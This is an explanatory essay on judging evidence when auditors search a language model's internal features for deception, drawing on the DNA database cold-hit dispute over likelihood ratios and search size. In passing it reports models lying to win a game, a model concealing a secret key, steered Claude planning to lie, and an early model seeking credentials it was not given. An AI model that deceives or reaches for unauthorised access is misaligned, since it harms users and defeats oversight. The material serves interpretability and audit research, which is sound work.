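# Weighing evidence from searching a model for incriminating internal features

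## Features, searches and likelihood ratios

Developers and outside auditors examine large language models for faults such as deception. They can read what a model writes and also search its internal computations for parts that respond to incriminating concepts. Such a search covers thousands or millions of items, so it may turn up something that looks incriminating even if the model doesn't have the fault. The strength of such evidence is a statistical question, similar to one that forensic scientists and lawyers have argued over since police began finding suspects by searching DNA databases.

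Suppose an auditor is checking a chatbot's answer to a user who asked whether a heater is safe to leave on overnight. The auditor runs the exchange through a dictionary of 32,768 internal features, each with a short English label. A few dozen are active, on themes such as household appliances and reassurance, and one of them is labeled "deception", though the answer reads as honest. That feature is a hit, meaning an item that a search flags as incriminating.

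Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, hosts a dictionary of this size, with 32,768 entries, for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Another language model labeled one entry "references to dishonesty in political or corporate contexts". The feature is active on 0.155% of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). It makes the model more likely to continue with "lies" or "falsehood", but also with "truthful" and "truth", so it may track honesty as a topic more than the act of lying.

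### What the auditor is looking at

While a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token and in every layer. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypotheses that models represent concepts as directions, and that they represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

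A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find these directions without telling it which concepts to look for. Its first half turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them below zero. Its second half tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant vector and F is the size of the dictionary. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so a few features account for each token, and many of those features match something a person can name.

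Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features. A dictionary can therefore contain many dead features and still lack one for the mechanism an auditor cares about.

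Features get their labels after training, when someone looks at the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, its top-activating examples, and guesses what they have in common. For tens of thousands of features, a language model does the guessing. In the procedure of *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the model receives ten documents on which the feature fires, with the active tokens marked, and ten on which it does not, and writes a description. A label is therefore a hypothesis based on a handful of texts. Researchers grade it on how well it predicts where the feature fires, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label with a good grade can still fail when the data change. The feature itself can also fail. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes features, in one common type of SAE, that seem to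 have a clear meaning in their top examples but do not fire when the same content is worded differently. The problem is worst for rare features.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, mapped one in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They gave the model a secret key, told it to keep the key hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They traced influence from words such as "hidden" through successive features to the output, and kept a link between two features if it appeared in at least 30% of 100 prompts. This produced a network around ten features, in which "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" fed into far more links than the others.

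An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, without using a feature dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the form that auditors at Anthropic used in 2026. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a short description. A second network, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to regenerate the activation. Training rewards both networks for accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

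That training objective does not require the description to be true, and verbalizers do confabulate. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, one may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right even when the detail is wrong, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens are more often correct. Critics also suspect that a verbalizer may guess at the text being processed without reading anything more from the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives good evidence against this in at least one setting. It tested three variants of one base model, each with a different concealed word. The variants processed identical text but yielded three different verbalizer answers, which guessing from the text cannot explain.

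### Likelihood ratios and the size of a search

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Bayes's rule then says how far to move:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter in a 1996 report on DNA evidence, gives an example in which the other evidence puts the odds that two DNA samples came from the same person at 1:2. The likelihood ratio is 10,000, so the posterior odds are 5,000:1. With the same ratio but prior odds of 1:100,000, the posterior odds would be 1:10, a probability of about 9%.

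The DNA evidence is equally good in both cases, because 1 unrelated person in 10,000 would match. With the long prior odds, the probability of a match given that somebody else left the sample is 0.0001, but the probability that somebody else left the sample given a match is about 0.91. Mistaking the first probability for the second is called the fallacy of the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy.

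An audit compares two hypotheses, that the model has the fault and that it does not. For one feature chosen in advance, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that the search flags the feature if the model has the fault. The denominator is the false-alarm rate (α), the probability that the search flags the feature if the model does not have the fault. For DNA the numerator is 1, barring laboratory error, because the true source always matches, but for a feature it may be much lower.

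In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a social-deduction game where lying about one's role was the way to win, and every model lied at least once. In the Gemma model whose features they inspected, one feature, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably during the lies. Others, including "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", did not fire during most of the lies. The samples were small and the team calls the findings preliminary. Still, missed lies lower a feature's likelihood ratio. If a feature fires in only one lie out of ten, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000, rather than the 10,000 it would give if the feature fired in every lie.

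All this applies to a single feature that the auditor picked beforehand. The auditor in the example searched for one instead, and the National Academies use coins to show why that matters. The chance that 20 fair coins all come up heads is about one in a million, so 20 heads would be good evidence of bias. But if the experiment is repeated often enough, fair coins will eventually produce 20 heads too.

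The same holds for a dictionary. Let the search size (m) be the number of items that could have produced a hit. If every feature is harmless and each has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the average number of false hits is

m × α = 32,768 × 1/10,000 ≈ 3.3

That average does not depend on whether the features fire independently. The chance of at least one false hit is about 96% if they do, and lower if false hits cluster. At the same rate, the roughly 12 million features that ever fired in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would yield nearly 1,200 false hits. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes a researcher studying sentiment who may find hundreds of features that seem to track it, many of them by chance. The formal corrections used for this problem in genomics also apply to features.

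The figure of 3.3 assumes that any of the 32,768 features could have counted against the model. An auditor who had written down 20 suspicious labels beforehand, and would have ignored everything else, has a search size of 20 and expects 0.002 false hits. The figure also assumes a false-hit rate per feature that may be too low. The dishonesty feature on Neuronpedia is active on 0.155% of tokens, which would be about one token in every three answers of 200 tokens if chat resembled the web text used to measure it. Counting a feature as a hit whenever it is active somewhere in the answer is then a very loose criterion, so the auditor also needs a threshold on strength.

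A long search makes at least one chance hit likely. It is less obvious how this affects the weight of the particular hit that was found, and statisticians disagreed about it in the DNA dispute.

### Three claims a hit might support

Even a hit that is not a coincidence could be evidence of different things. It might show that the model encodes the concept of deception, meaning that something in its activations reliably corresponds to the concept. It might show that the concept drives the model's behaviour, so that its answer would have been different without it. Or it might show that the model is disposed to deceive, meaning that it tends to mislead people across a range of situations without being instructed to.

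A model trained on a large body of text easily learns to encode betrayal, because the text contains many stories about it. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions such as "How are you doing?", one of the most active features concerned artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. They warn that this does not imply malicious goals, since the model may use such a feature when explaining that it is harmless.

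An honest model and a deceptive one will both almost certainly contain a deception feature, so the likelihood ratio for its existence is close to 1, and finding it barely changes the odds that a model is deceptive. When the feature fires is more informative, but only after irrelevant cases are excluded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring in which staff flagged training transcripts where a feature of concern peaked in the top 1% relative to a reference set. They then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

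Finding that a model encodes a concept does not show that the model uses it. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which of those directions, if any, the model relies on. To find out, researchers have to intervene, usually by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction during computation to see whether behaviour changes. When Templeton and colleagues forced a secrecy feature to five times its highest observed strength, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. This shows what the feature can do at that strength, but it does not show that the feature shaped an answer Claude gave without steering.

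A feature can also affect behaviour in an unexpected direction. Anthropic took an episode in which an early version of Mythos Preview had looked for login credentials it had not been given, and amplified an "unsafe and risky code" feature. The model then looked for credentials less often, because it more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced this behaviour, but the model instead attempted the task by ordinary means. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the idea of the act and a sense that it is wrong. An auditor who saw the feature activate and inferred that it was pushing the model towards the act could have been wrong about the direction of its effect.

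Experiments on deception features conflict. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered more than 100 of them in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying about its role, although steering a feature for bananas stopped it mentioning bananas. Lim and colleagues got the opposite result in Qwen3-4B. Suppressing their ten main features made the model reveal the key in every case where it had been hiding it. Amplifying the features had less consistent effects, causing concealment in only 21% of the cases where the model had been open and undoing half of the existing concealment.

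The two teams chose their features differently, which probably explains part of the gap. DeLeeuw and colleagues selected features by their labels. Lim and colleagues kept a feature only if steering it had already flipped an answer, and then measured the effect on the same set of 100 prompts, which makes a large result more likely. The behaviours differed too, since lying to win a game is more complicated than withholding a string of characters.

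Lim and colleagues' result is decent evidence that certain features drive concealment in that model. It is almost no evidence about whether the model is disposed to deceive, because the model was hiding the key on instruction, and a model with no tendency to mislead anyone would have done the same. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* describes a more general difficulty. Calling something strategic deception attributes beliefs and desires to a system, whereas features and circuits describe an algorithm, and it is not clear how to get from one description to the other. An auditor may not need to settle that question fully, but to support a claim about disposition they do need cases where the model misleads people unprompted in varied settings, and some evidence that the flagged feature is involved in those cases.

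## The dispute over DNA database matches

A DNA profile records the variants a person carries at a small number of sites on the genome, which forensic scientists call loci. Unrelated people occasionally share a profile, so when an expert tells a court that a suspect matches a crime-scene stain, the court also needs the match probability (p), the probability that an unrelated person has the stain's profile. *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999) distinguishes two ways the police can arrive at a match. In a confirmation case, other evidence points to someone and the police then test him. In a trawl case, they have no suspect, so they compare the stain with every profile in a database and investigate whoever matches. Lawyers often call such a match a cold hit.

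Database trawls became routine in the 1990s. By October 1998 the database for England and Wales held 360,000 profiles and had matched 28,000 people to crime scenes. Statisticians disagreed about whether a cold hit is weaker evidence than the same match in a confirmation case, and their answers differed by a factor as large as the number of profiles in the database. Unless otherwise stated, the calculations below assume that exactly one profile in the database matches, that the laboratory makes no mistakes and that the people involved are unrelated.

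### Two reports from the National Research Council

The earliest official answer, and the most cautious, came in 1992 from a committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies. The committee warned that a trawl "fishes through the databank, trying out many hypotheses" (quoted by Donnelly and Friedman). It noted that if 1 person in 10,000 has a profile, there is about a 10% chance of a coincidental match in a databank of 1,000 people. It wanted the police to treat a cold hit only as grounds for taking a new sample and testing additional loci. The jury would hear the match probability for the additional loci, but not for the loci that had produced the hit.

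Testing the suspect at new loci and presenting only those results removes the effect of the search, because the new loci weren't used to choose the suspect, but it also discards a lot of good evidence. Donnelly and Friedman imagine a trawl of 100,000 profiles that finds one match, on a profile that an unrelated person would share with a probability of 1 in 10 million. The suspect then also matches at independent loci, where the probability is 1 in a million. The probability that an unrelated person would match at every locus is 1 in 10 trillion, yet the jury would hear only the figure of 1 in a million. Some stains also contain too little DNA to test a second set of loci. *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database* (Balding and Donnelly, 1996) notes that a prosecution might then fail despite a strong match. It adds that courts don't usually exclude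 a fingerprint match because a search of fingerprint records led to the suspect.

A second committee dropped the restriction in 1996 and replaced it with a multiplication. Its argument rested on the experiment with 20 coins, with every profile in the database counting as one more trial in which fair coins might all come up heads. The committee took as its hypothesis that nobody in the database left the stain, and asked how likely the search would then be to find at least one match. That probability is at most

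n × p

where n is the number of profiles in the database. For a match probability of one in a million and 1,000 profiles, the National Academies get 0.001. They recommended that experts make this multiplication after every database search, so a jury would hear one in a thousand instead of one in a million. This is the np rule.

*The value of cold-hits in DNA identification (2)*, a post on Probably?, a blog about Bayesian data analysis, objects that np does not behave like a probability. If 1 person in 10 has a profile and the database holds 10 people, np is 1, but a match is not certain. The exact probability of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 65% here. The objection is correct but minor, because the committee presented np as an upper bound, and in its example the exact probability differs from the np value of 0.001 by less than one part in a thousand. The serious disagreement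 was over whether a jury should care about this probability at all.

### Stockmarr's objection to hypotheses chosen by the data

The 1996 report also described the evidence with a likelihood ratio. In a confirmation case the ratio is 1/p, and the committee said to divide it by n if the hypothesis is that someone in the database left the stain. Anders Stockmarr, a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, justified this figure more fully in a 1999 *Biometrics* article.

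Mortera and Dawid (2008) retell Stockmarr's argument in *Probability and Evidence*. Before the search, nobody could have formulated the hypothesis that this particular man was the source, because nothing had drawn attention to him. The hypothesis came from the data, and Stockmarr thought it wrong to use the same data to measure support for it. He proposed instead testing the hypothesis that the source is in the database, which the police could have written down in advance. Once the search has produced a single match, this is logically equivalent to the hypothesis that the matching man is the source.

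The evidence is that exactly one profile matched. If the source is in the database, his own profile is certain to match and the other n − 1 must all fail to, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. If the source is not in the database, any one of the n people could be the single coincidental match, and the probability is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the former by the latter gives

likelihood ratio = 1/(np)

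For 1,000 profiles and a match probability of one in a million, the ratio is 1,000, against a million in a confirmation case.

Stockmarr's worry is familiar in science, where a researcher who picks a hypothesis after seeing the data can find apparent support for almost anything. Donnelly and Friedman reply that the man was always a suspect in a limited sense, as was everyone the police had not ruled out. An investigator could have given him a probability before the search, and it would have been tiny. The prior odds therefore already include the lack of any earlier suspicion, and reducing the likelihood ratio as well would count it twice.

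They also show that 1/(np) can give odd results if a court treats it as evidence about the suspect. Suppose a stain has degraded so badly that 1 person in 1,000 would match, and the police search 10,000 profiles and find one match. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, and because this is below 1, the defence could claim that the match helps to clear the man. But the ratio is evidence against the source being in the database, since about 11 matches would be expected if the source were there. If 100,000 people could equally well have left the stain, the probability that the source is in the database falls from 10% to about 1.1%. The probability that this man is the source rises from 0.001% to the same 1.1%, so the match is strong evidence against him even though he is probably innocent.

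### Balding and Donnelly's likelihood ratio

Balding and Donnelly kept the hypothesis that a court has to decide, which is that the suspect left the stain. They compared the probability of all the DNA evidence if he did with its probability if he did not. That evidence includes his match and the failure of the other n − 1 people in the database to match. The likelihood ratio is the product of a match factor and an exclusion factor.

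The match factor compares the probability of the suspect's match under the two hypotheses. He is certain to match if he is the source and matches with probability p if he is not, so the factor is 1/p, the same as in a confirmation case. Balding and Donnelly note that it might be slightly larger, because each person who lacks the profile adds a little evidence that the profile is rare.

The exclusion factor is the probability that no one else in the database matches if the suspect is the source of the stain, divided by the same probability if the suspect is not the source. Another person could match by coincidence in either case, but could match because they left the stain only if the suspect did not. Finding no other matches is therefore somewhat more probable if the suspect is the source, so the factor is greater than 1.

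Its size follows from two assumptions. The search never misses the true source, and coincidental matches are equally likely whether the suspect or someone outside the database left the stain. If the suspect is innocent, the others can then all fail to match only when the source is outside the database, so

exclusion factor = 1 / P(source is outside the database, given that the suspect is not the source)

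Now let N be the number of people who could have left the stain, with the whole database among them, and suppose that all were equally likely to have done so before the DNA evidence. Setting the suspect aside leaves N − 1 people, of whom N − n are outside the database. The probability in the formula is (N − n)/(N − 1), and its reciprocal is 1 + (n − 1)/(N − n). The full likelihood ratio, in the form that Storvik and Egeland (2006), in *The DNA database search controversy revisited*, give it, is

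likelihood ratio = (1 + (n − 1)/(N − n)) × 1/p

With 1,000 profiles, a million possible sources and a match probability of one in a million, the exclusion factor is 1.001. The likelihood ratio is about 1,001,000, roughly a thousand times the figure from the 1996 report. The search strengthens the evidence by a tenth of a percent because it eliminates 999 of the other possible sources. If the database held half the possible sources, the factor would be about 2.

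Balding and Donnelly test the formula on a database that contains everyone on earth. If exactly one person matches, that person left the stain. N − n is then zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite, as it should be. Under the np rule, however, 1/(np) keeps getting smaller as the database grows, even when it includes everyone. The 1996 committee acknowledged that a search of the whole population should give a definitive answer, and wrote that the analysis "must take this into account" when a database covers a large share of the population. Donnelly and Friedman object that the committee never explained how.

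Another problem with the np rule is that it makes the strength of a case depend on the order in which the police find the evidence. A shaky eyewitness might identify a man whose DNA then matches, or a trawl might find the man first and the police find the eyewitness afterwards. The jury hears the same testimony both times, and Balding and Donnelly see no reason for it to reach different conclusions. Under the rule, a defence lawyer could even ask the police to run a suspect's matching profile against every available database and, if no one else matched, argue that the extra searching had weakened the case. Balding and Donnelly also reject the correction when the police compare one suspect with stains from many unsolved crimes.

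Donnelly and Friedman replaced the 1996 committee's coin experiment with a different one. Someone drops a coin known to be biased into a piggy bank full of coins that look the same. A tester takes out a handful and flips each one 20 times. One lands heads every time, and the rest land heads about half the time. The other coins' ordinary results make it slightly more likely that the 20-heads coin is the one dropped in.

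The two coin stories lead to different conclusions because they start from different background knowledge. In the committee's version, every coin may be fair, so a long enough series of trials will produce a false alarm. In Donnelly and Friedman's version, there is definitely a biased coin to find. A criminal case resembles the second version, because somebody left the stain. The lecture slides *Interpretation of DNA evidence as a paradigm for speaker recognition* reject the comparison with multiple hypothesis tests partly because one of the hypotheses is known in advance to be true. The probabilities of all the possible sources must add up to 1, so excluding one person raises the total probability of the others. Without that constraint, eliminating 999 people would not make the remaining candidates more likely to be the source.

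Balding and Donnelly limit their claim to the DNA evidence. They concede that the overall case may be much weaker after a trawl than in a confirmation case, because the police may find nothing else against the suspect, or may find that he has a plausible alibi. Donnelly and Friedman cite the English case of Regina v. Adams, a rape prosecution in which the other evidence against the defendant was essentially that he lived and worked in the area. The victim did not pick Adams out of a line-up. She had described a man in his early twenties, but thought Adams looked to be in his forties. His girlfriend testified that he had been with her all night. Donnelly and Friedman also warn that evidence found after a cold hit may be less reliable than it looks, because the police and witnesses may already believe they have the right man.

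### How both likelihood ratios lead to the same odds

In a 2001 comment on Stockmarr's article, A. P. Dawid showed that the two sides were dividing the same calculation differently. Changing the hypothesis changes the prior odds as well as the likelihood ratio. Mortera and Dawid explain that, before the search, the odds that the source is somewhere in the database are about n times the odds that he is one particular member of it. Stockmarr's likelihood ratio is smaller by about the same factor, and the two changes cancel exactly.

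For the hypothesis about the suspect, with equal prior probabilities, the calculation is

1/(N − 1) × (N − 1)/((N − n)p) = 1/((N − n)p)

The middle term is Balding and Donnelly's likelihood ratio in a more compact form. For the hypothesis about the database it is

n/(N − n) × 1/(np) = 1/((N − n)p)

With 1,000 profiles, a million possible sources and a match probability of one in a million, both lines give odds of about 1 to 1, or a 50% chance, that the man who matched is the source.

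*Forensic Identification* (2012), a paper on searches for relatives of an unknown person, helps to explain why Stockmarr's ratio is so much smaller. If every member of a database is equally likely beforehand to be the person sought, the results favour that person being in the database only when the average likelihood ratio across its members is above 1. In a search with one match, one member has a ratio of 1/p and everyone else has a ratio of zero, so the average is 1/(np). Stockmarr's figure is this average, which combines the strong evidence against one man with the zeros of everyone the same search has cleared.

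The 1996 report already contained this reconciliation, in an appendix that uses Bayesian reasoning to derive the same expression for the posterior odds for the matching person. Donnelly and Friedman noticed this, but did not think it made the argument harmless. Jurors consider the other evidence against the defendant, not against the database. If they start from the defendant's prior odds of about one in a million and an expert gives them a likelihood ratio of 1,000, they will get a probability of 0.1% when the correct answer is 50%. The opposite mistake is just as bad. Someone who starts from the odds that the source is in the database, about 1 to 999, and multiplies by a million will get 99.9%.

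Meester and Sjerps concluded in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003) that likelihood ratios have a basic difficulty here, which an analyst can avoid by focusing on the posterior odds. They showed this with a problem that involves no database. In a version described by Mortera and Dawid, two culprits each left a stain, one on a pillow and one on a sheet, and a suspect matches the pillow stain. The likelihood ratio is 1/(2p) for the hypothesis that he was one of the two culprits and 1/p for the hypothesis that he left the pillow stain. Given the evidence, he is guilty only if he left that stain, so the hypotheses are either both true or both false. The ratios differ because, before the test, he was twice as likely to be one of the two culprits as to be the one who left the pillow stain.

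Storvik and Egeland reached the same result without relying on likelihood ratios. They treated a database search as a procedure that names a culprit whenever exactly one profile matches, and worked out how often it names the wrong person. For this to happen the source must be outside the database and one of its members must match by coincidence:

P(one match, wrong person) = (N − n)/N × np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

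When the database is a small part of the population and p is small, this is close to np. The np rule therefore approximates a real error rate, but the rate is for all searches, including those that find nobody. A defendant is in court because a search did find someone. Storvik and Egeland accordingly divided by the probability that a search produces exactly one match, and got

P(wrong person, given one match) = (N − n)p / (1 + (N − n)p)

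This is 1 minus the Bayesian posterior probability, which is 1/(1 + (N − n)p).

In a million searches with the same numbers as before, the source would be in the database in 1,000, and about 999 of those searches would return him as the only match. In the other 999,000, the source would not be in the database, and about 998 searches would return one innocent person. Only about 1 search in 1,000 would identify the wrong person, as the np rule indicates, but about half of the people identified would be innocent.

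Storvik and Egeland point out that the unconditional error rate is always lower than the conditional one, so the np rule is not always as cautious as its reputation suggests. It is cautious as a replacement for the match probability, because np is larger. But anyone who reads np as the chance that the defendant is innocent will underestimate that chance whenever the database covers less than about half of the possible sources and p is small enough for coincidental matches to be rare. In the example, np is too low by a factor of 500.

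### The Puckett case

In 1972 someone raped and murdered Diana Sylvester in California. Decades later, investigators compared DNA from the crime with a database of 338,000 profiles, and John Puckett was the only match. According to Probably?'s *False positives*, an expert witness said the profile occurs in 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men. The other evidence against Puckett was that he had earlier rape convictions and had been in the area at the time.

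Bicka Barlow, who presented the DNA argument for the defence, applied the np rule:

np = 338,000 / 1,100,000 ≈ 0.31

By this calculation, the search had almost a one in three chance of matching someone even if the murderer was not in the database. That figure, np, is an upper bound, and the exact probability is about 26%. The corresponding likelihood ratio, 1/(np), is 3.25, compared with 1.1 million for a match in a confirmation case.

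Neither side's number is the probability that Puckett left the stain. Calculating that probability requires a figure for how many men, N, could have left it. The table uses two illustrative values of N, counts everyone in the database as a possible source, and leaves out the non-DNA evidence for now.

| | N = 1 million | N = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds that Puckett is the source | 1 to 999,999 | 1 to 9,999,999 |
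| Likelihood ratio for Puckett | 1.66 million | 1.14 million |
| Prior odds that the source is in the database | 0.511 | 0.035 |
| Likelihood ratio for the database, 1/(np) | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Posterior odds by either route | 1.66 | 0.114 |
| Probability that Puckett is the source | 62% | 10% |

With 10 million possible sources, about nine other men would be expected to share the profile, and the search ruled out only a small part of that population. The DNA evidence alone then leaves a 90% chance that Puckett is not the source, which is far more favorable to him than the one in three his side put forward. The search made little difference. If the police had chosen Puckett at random, tested only him, and found the same match, the probabilities that he was the source would have been 52% and 9.9%.

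The rest of the evidence can change these figures a great deal. The odds that the matching man is the source equal his prior probability divided by the product of p and the total prior probability of everyone outside the database. If Puckett's record and his presence in the area made him 100 times as likely to be the murderer as the average man outside the database, the probability would rise from 10% to 92%, even with 10 million possible sources. Many other men in the database also had criminal records, but this does not affect the result because their DNA does not match.

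The defence also used comparisons from Arizona, where officials looked for similar profiles in a state database of about 65,000 people. Probably? reports that they found 122 pairs of people who matched at 9 of 13 loci, 20 pairs who matched at 10 and one pair who matched at 12. The search compared every profile with every other, which makes about 2.1 billion pairs, whereas a trawl compares one stain with 65,000 profiles. A pair could also match on any of the 715 possible sets of 9 loci. These differences help explain why the search found so many matches when match probabilities are put at one in millions or billions. Each of these pairs would have counted as a mismatch on the full set of 13 loci.

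The Arizona counts show that coincidences are common when a search can make billions of comparisons, but they are not good evidence that the match probability for a particular stain is wrong. The National Academies had already made a similar count. Among the 24.5 million pairs in a set of about 7,000 profiles, one pair matched at four loci and none matched at five or more.

### Where statisticians and courts ended up

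Most statisticians who work on forensic evidence hold that a cold hit is at least as strong as the same match in a confirmation case. *The DNA database search controversy* (Balding, 2002) describes the positions of Stockmarr and the 1996 report as contrary to those of many statisticians in the area. Storvik and Egeland wrote that most scientists in the field prefer the likelihood ratio for the suspect. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni, 2012) calls this the prevalent and best supported view but notes that some professional bodies still recommend otherwise. All of these authors reject the np rule as a measure of evidence, so they are not neutral sources on what the field believes. Even so, the main official body on the other side accepted their mathematics.

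The DNA Advisory Board issued guidance on DNA evidence through the FBI. Its *Statistical and Population Genetics Issues Affecting the Evaluation of the Frequency* (2000) describes a murder in which the only evidence is saliva on a cigarette butt. The match probability is 1 in 100,000, and a search of 100,000 profiles finds one match. Balding and Donnelly's approach gives a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, and the np rule gives 1. The board agreed that both calculations are correct. It endorsed the np rule because American criminal courts had not adopted Bayesian reasoning for DNA evidence, and because it feared that jurors who were not given prior odds would treat a likelihood ratio of 100,000 as close to proof.

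That fear is reasonable, but a likelihood ratio of 1 is also misleading. Suppose a million people could have left the cigarette butt, and 100,000 of them are in the database. A ratio of 1 means that the probability that the source is in the database is 10% both before and after the search. But that 10% was spread over 100,000 people before the search, and afterwards it all falls on the one man who matched. His probability of being the source has risen from one in a million to one in ten. He should not be convicted on that alone, but a detective should not ignore it.

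American appeal courts have mostly allowed prosecutors to present the uncorrected match probability, including the District of Columbia Court of Appeals in United States v. Jenkins (2005) and the California Supreme Court in People v. Nelson (2008). Both courts treated the choice of statistic as a question of relevance and found the rarity of the profile relevant even after a trawl. The judge in Puckett's trial kept the 1 in 3 figure from the jurors, who heard 1 in 1.1 million and convicted him.

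The np rule is also hard to apply in court. Jurors who learn that a defendant's profile was in a police database may infer that he has a criminal record. Mortera and Dawid say that evidence of the search is usually inadmissible for this or similar reasons, and an expert can hardly explain a correction for the size of a database that the jury must not know about. They add that leaving out the search does not normally hurt the defendant, since including it would slightly strengthen the case against him.

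The remaining question is mostly which likelihood ratio an expert should report. *DNA database matches* (2020), a review of the whole dispute, treats the mathematics as settled and favors 1/p for some searches and 1/(np) for others. The choice depends on circumstances such as whether the police already had a suspect in mind and whether the expert knows anything about the person who matched, and partly on which ratio is closer to the posterior odds. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) dissents, arguing that neither camp is completely right if one reasons from likelihoods alone.

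*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) suggests that each camp is right about a different kind of search. When the number of people searched times the false-match rate is far below 1, as with a full modern DNA profile, a match is nearly decisive. When the product is far above 1, as in mass surveillance that flags people on several weak attributes, false matches far outnumber true ones and Stockmarr's caution applies. The warning is useful for searches that flag many people at once, but it doesn't settle a case like Puckett's, where the product is 0.3. With a single match, the result depends on (N − n)p, the expected number of untested people who would match.

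The greatest uncertainty is then in the prior. The National Academies advise that experts who use Bayes's rule show posterior probabilities for a range of priors, because the jury has to judge the other evidence. For Puckett, the posterior probability was 62% with equal priors over 1 million men and 10% with equal priors over 10 million. An investigator who thought there was a 50% chance that the database of 338,000 contained the murderer, and had no reason to single out any of its members, would multiply prior odds of 1 by 3.25 to get a posterior probability of 76%.

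## What the DNA argument implies for a model

After the dispute over cold hits, most statisticians agreed on the arithmetic. To apply it to an AI model, an auditor has to decide what corresponds to the suspect and whether there is a crime to explain.

### Two ways to map the terms

In the obvious mapping, each feature corresponds to a person with a profile in the database. The stain is some bad behaviour, such as a lie in a transcript, and the suspect is the feature that the search flags. The false-alarm rate α replaces the match probability p. The auditor also needs the chance c that the real mechanism is among the m items searched, just as the police need the chance that the source is in the database. The sensitivity s is the probability that the search flags the mechanism if it is there, which DNA calculations usually set to 1.

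An auditor deciding whether to trust a model can also treat the whole model as a single suspect facing thousands of possible accusations. This is closer to another kind of search that Balding and Donnelly analysed, in which the police compare one man's DNA profile with stains from many unsolved crimes.

| DNA term | Each feature is a suspect | The model is the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | The flagged feature | The whole model |
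| Stain | One documented act, such as a lie | The internal trace that one possible fault would leave |
| Collection searched | The dictionary of features | A list of such traces |
| Match | The search links a feature to the act | The model shows one of the traces |

Suppose the man matches the stain from one crime and none of the others. By the logic of the np rule, the match would be weaker evidence by a factor equal to the number of stains. Balding and Donnelly instead multiply the usual likelihood ratio for the match, 1/p, by a factor for the stains that did not match. This factor is the probability of those non-matches if he left the matching stain, divided by their probability if he did not. Either way, he shares a profile with whoever left the matching stain. If that profile is missing from the other scenes, that person did not commit the other crimes. This is about equally probable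 whether or not he is that person, so the factor is almost exactly 1. It is slightly higher than 1, partly because the results exclude one more person from the other crimes if he is innocent. Balding and Donnelly call such effects extremely weak.

An example shows why the number of stains does not affect how likely a match is to be true. Suppose a million people could have left each of 1,000 stains, the match probability is one in a million, and nothing else connects the man to any of the crimes. The police should expect 0.001 true matches and about 0.001 coincidental ones. If they compare him with a single stain, both figures are a thousand times smaller. A match has about a 50% chance of being true either way, because each extra stain adds about as much to the chance of a true match as to the chance of a false one.

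The DNA argument works because every stain comes from a crime known to have happened, whereas a feature in a dictionary is not evidence that anything happened. If an auditor switches to a dictionary twice as large, the expected number of false hits doubles, but the model is no more likely to be deceptive. True hits become more common only if the larger dictionary captures a mechanism that the smaller one missed.

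Balding and Donnelly's argument applies when the auditor adds a separate fault to the search. An auditor who looks for deception and then for sabotage has no reason to discount a deception hit because of the second search, since sabotage has its own prior probability. The added search raises the chance of wrongly accusing the model of something, but the evidence for deception weakens only when the auditor spreads the prior probability of deception over more items.

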